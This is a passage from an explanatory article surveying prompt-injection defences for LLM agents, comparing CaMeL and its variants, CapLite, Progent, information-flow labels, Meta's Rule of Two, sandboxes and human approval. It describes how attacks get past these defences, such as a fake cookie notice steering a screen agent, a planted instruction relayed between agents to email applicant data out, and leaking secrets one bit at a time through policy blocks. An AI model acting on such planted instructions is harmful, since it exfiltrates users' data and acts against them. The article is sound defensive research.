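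| Defence | What the model writes | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 2,322 | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | Permissions for each tool | 676 | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| IPIGuard | A graph of planned tool calls | 435 | 40.1% | 60,500 |
| DRIFT | A planned sequence and a checklist | 214 | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | A program | 20 | 24.9% | 93,700 |
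| CapLite | A plan, but no permissions | 0 | 28.1% | 17,100 |

If the model writes permissions that are too broad, an attack gets through, whereas a faulty CaMeL program makes the task fail, which happened in up to 68% of runs on one model. CapLite lets the agent change something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines what the change affects. It would have asked about Bob's address, which appears only in the notes. Xu and colleagues tested CapLite against two attacks aimed at its design, and neither succeeded. But CapLite doesn't restrict the wording of a message or of the final answer, so an attacker could still falsify either.

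### When the plan depends on what the agent reads

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey that examined the trade-offs of 41 defence projects, found that most can't support tasks whose next step depends on something the agent reads. For example, a user who asks an assistant to fix whatever a bug report describes can't say in advance which files the assistant should change.

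Agents that operate a computer through its screen have this problem at almost every step. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each situation it could foresee, such as a cookie notice covering the page. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure may overstate the design's performance, because the results count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds.

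An attacker can't add a branch to the program but can influence which one the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step for closing any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the fake one and opened the attacker's website. A policy has little to check here, because the position of a click on the screen doesn't show what the click will do. The team tried comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and using another model as a second check, but found ways around both.

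CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL and running on GPT-5.2. The user asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent included the resulting summary in its request to a messaging agent. The messaging agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added a step that emailed the data to an outsider. OpenClaw had a similar fault in how it handled group messages, since it gave a stranger's words the owner's authority.

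On a wider set of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The rate fell to zero when the researchers sent instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. This separation made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's policies for all these tests. A rule that allowed email only to known contacts could have stopped the applicant data from leaving, but a rule based on the data's labels might not have, because the text arrived as a trusted request.

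### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are a form of information-flow control, a much older technique for tracking where a program's data came from and where it may go. In the scheme that Garby and colleagues use for their examples, a value can be untrusted, secret, both or neither. When a program combines two values *a* and *b*, the result gets the labels of both:

label(*a* combined with *b*) = label(*a*) ∪ label(*b*)

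A summary based on a stranger's email and a salary file is untrusted because of the email and secret because of the file. The software can block untrusted values from determining who receives a payment and secret ones from being sent outside the company. This prevents altered details and data leaks, which planning alone can allow even when every action in the plan is legitimate.

The protection works only if the labels follow the data everywhere. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL could lose a value's untrusted label when a program inserted that value into a longer text. CaMeL also doesn't track labels in the part of the software that retries after an error. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so a long series of attempts could reveal that secret one bit at a time. Radware's ZombieAgent attack on ChatGPT used a similar method.

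Strict labels also block legitimate work. FIDES, another system that hides tool results from its planner, can exempt values with few possible answers, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, can declare an untrusted value acceptable, which leaves a record for an auditor. With GPT-5.2, it completed 36 of 48 banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded.

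Both successes came from the same combination of task and attack. The user had asked the agent to make a payment as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent did what the user asked, so a label could have prevented the payment only by ruling out all payments based on files. When the researchers removed Randori's ability to make exceptions, it completed 30 tasks with another model, Qwen3.7-plus, down from 36.

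A policy that checks each action separately can also miss problems in the sequence of actions. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the entire program before it runs. In the paper's example, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If a path through the program skips the approval, the checker reports it, and the planning model can repair the program before any action runs.

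### Design patterns and the Rule of Two

A developer can also accept a less capable agent in exchange for security. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by 11 authors from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, describes patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks (described in Willison, 2025). In the strictest pattern, a model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results, so instructions hidden in those results can't reach it. A customer-service bot built this way could open a refund form, but it couldn't read a customer's letter and decide whether a refund was due. The protection disappears if a developer later lets the model read the results to make the bot more helpful.

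Meta's Agents Rule of Two, also from 2025, is a simpler test and resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft. Within a session, an unsupervised agent should do no more than two of three things: read untrusted input, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate with the outside world. Because the third includes making changes, the rule covers unwanted payments and deleted files as well as leaks.

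An email assistant that reads messages from strangers, searches private files and sends replies does all three, so under this rule it would need a person to supervise it. A company can also misjudge what its agent can do. Gemini's ability to create calendar events might have looked harmless until Miggo used it to extract private data. An agent that follows the rule can still cause harm. If it reads web pages and private files but can't act on them, a page with false information can mislead its user.

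### Least privilege, sandboxes and human approval

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. If Gemini had been able to read the calendar but not add events, Miggo's attack could not have written the stolen summary there. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode applies this principle in a shipped product. Restricting an agent with one narrow job may barely reduce its usefulness. The developer of a general assistant doesn't know what its next task will be, so they have to grant broad access or decide what to allow for each request.

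Software can make that decision, with mixed results. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Progent had the model set the permissions for each request, which cut successful attacks by about 70% and completed tasks by about a quarter. Larger models didn't set safer permissions. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% for the smallest model to 14.2% for the largest, partly because the larger models followed planted instructions more often. The tool filter that Sakib and colleagues tested was safer but reduced completed tasks even more. Least privilege also can't prevent the misuse of access that a task requires, as in the theft from Grok's wallet.

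A sandbox limits the damage when an agent runs hostile code, so it is the most direct protection against attacks like Rehberger's on Claude Code. His program would still have run, but in a well-isolated environment it would have found no passwords and no route to the developer's other files. But many coding tasks need something from outside, such as a package from the internet or a key for publishing the software, and every exception is a possible way out. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on using CaMeL in companies, notes that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can still send private data out in a plausible message. It recommends combining the sandbox with checks on where the data in each call came from.

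Human approval could in principle stop any attack that requires a visible action. But it takes up the user's time, and an agent that has to wait for approval can't work unattended. People also approve too readily, as most of the paid testers did in Anthropic's study of Claude Code. Expertise doesn't solve this. Willison gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

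An approval request may also leave out what the user needs to know, as Cursor's dialog did, or cover far more than the user realises, as in Zenity's attack on Claude in Chrome. Requests are more useful when they are rare and show the exact recipient, amount or file. CaMeL's question about Bob's address would be that specific, but the user would still have to know his correct address.

### Paths that these designs leave open

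CaMeL and similar designs mainly protect an agent from text it reads while working, and they trust much of the rest of the system. CaMeL's planning model reads the tool descriptions, and CapLite explicitly trusts the tools and their documentation, so a poisoned description can influence the plan. Dehghantanha lists the model's weights, which fine-tuning changes, among the components whose compromise undermines the whole system's security. If a stranger had trained the model to steal, a policy might still block a payment, but it wouldn't stop the model from giving customers a false telephone number. Screening training data addresses that risk, and none of these designs replaces it.

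The entries below follow from how each design works, not from a test of every combination.

| Attack path | Planning before reading | Labels and policies | Least privilege and sandboxes | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in tool results, files or web pages | Blocks unplanned actions | Block actions based on untrusted values | Limit the damage | Helps if the user spots the change |
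| False facts in retrieved documents | No protection | Help only if the fact affects an action | Little protection | Little protection |
| Poisoned tool descriptions | No protection | Help if a policy covers the action | Limit the damage | Helps if the request shows every detail |
| Hostile code in a tool or package | No protection | Little protection | Limit the damage | Helps only before the code runs |
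| Poisoned memory | Helps if the planner doesn't read the memory | Help if labels survive storage | Limit the damage | Helps if the user reviews new entries |
| Text passed between agents | Fails if data arrives as a request | Help if labels travel with the text | Limit the damage | Helps if the user sees the final action |
| Fine-tuning data poisoned by a stranger | No protection | May block some actions, but not false answers | Limit actions, but not false answers | Little protection |
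| Safeguards removed by a fine-tuning customer | No protection | No protection against harmful answers | No protection against harmful answers | No protection, since the user is the attacker |
| Leaks through shared caches or packet sizes | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
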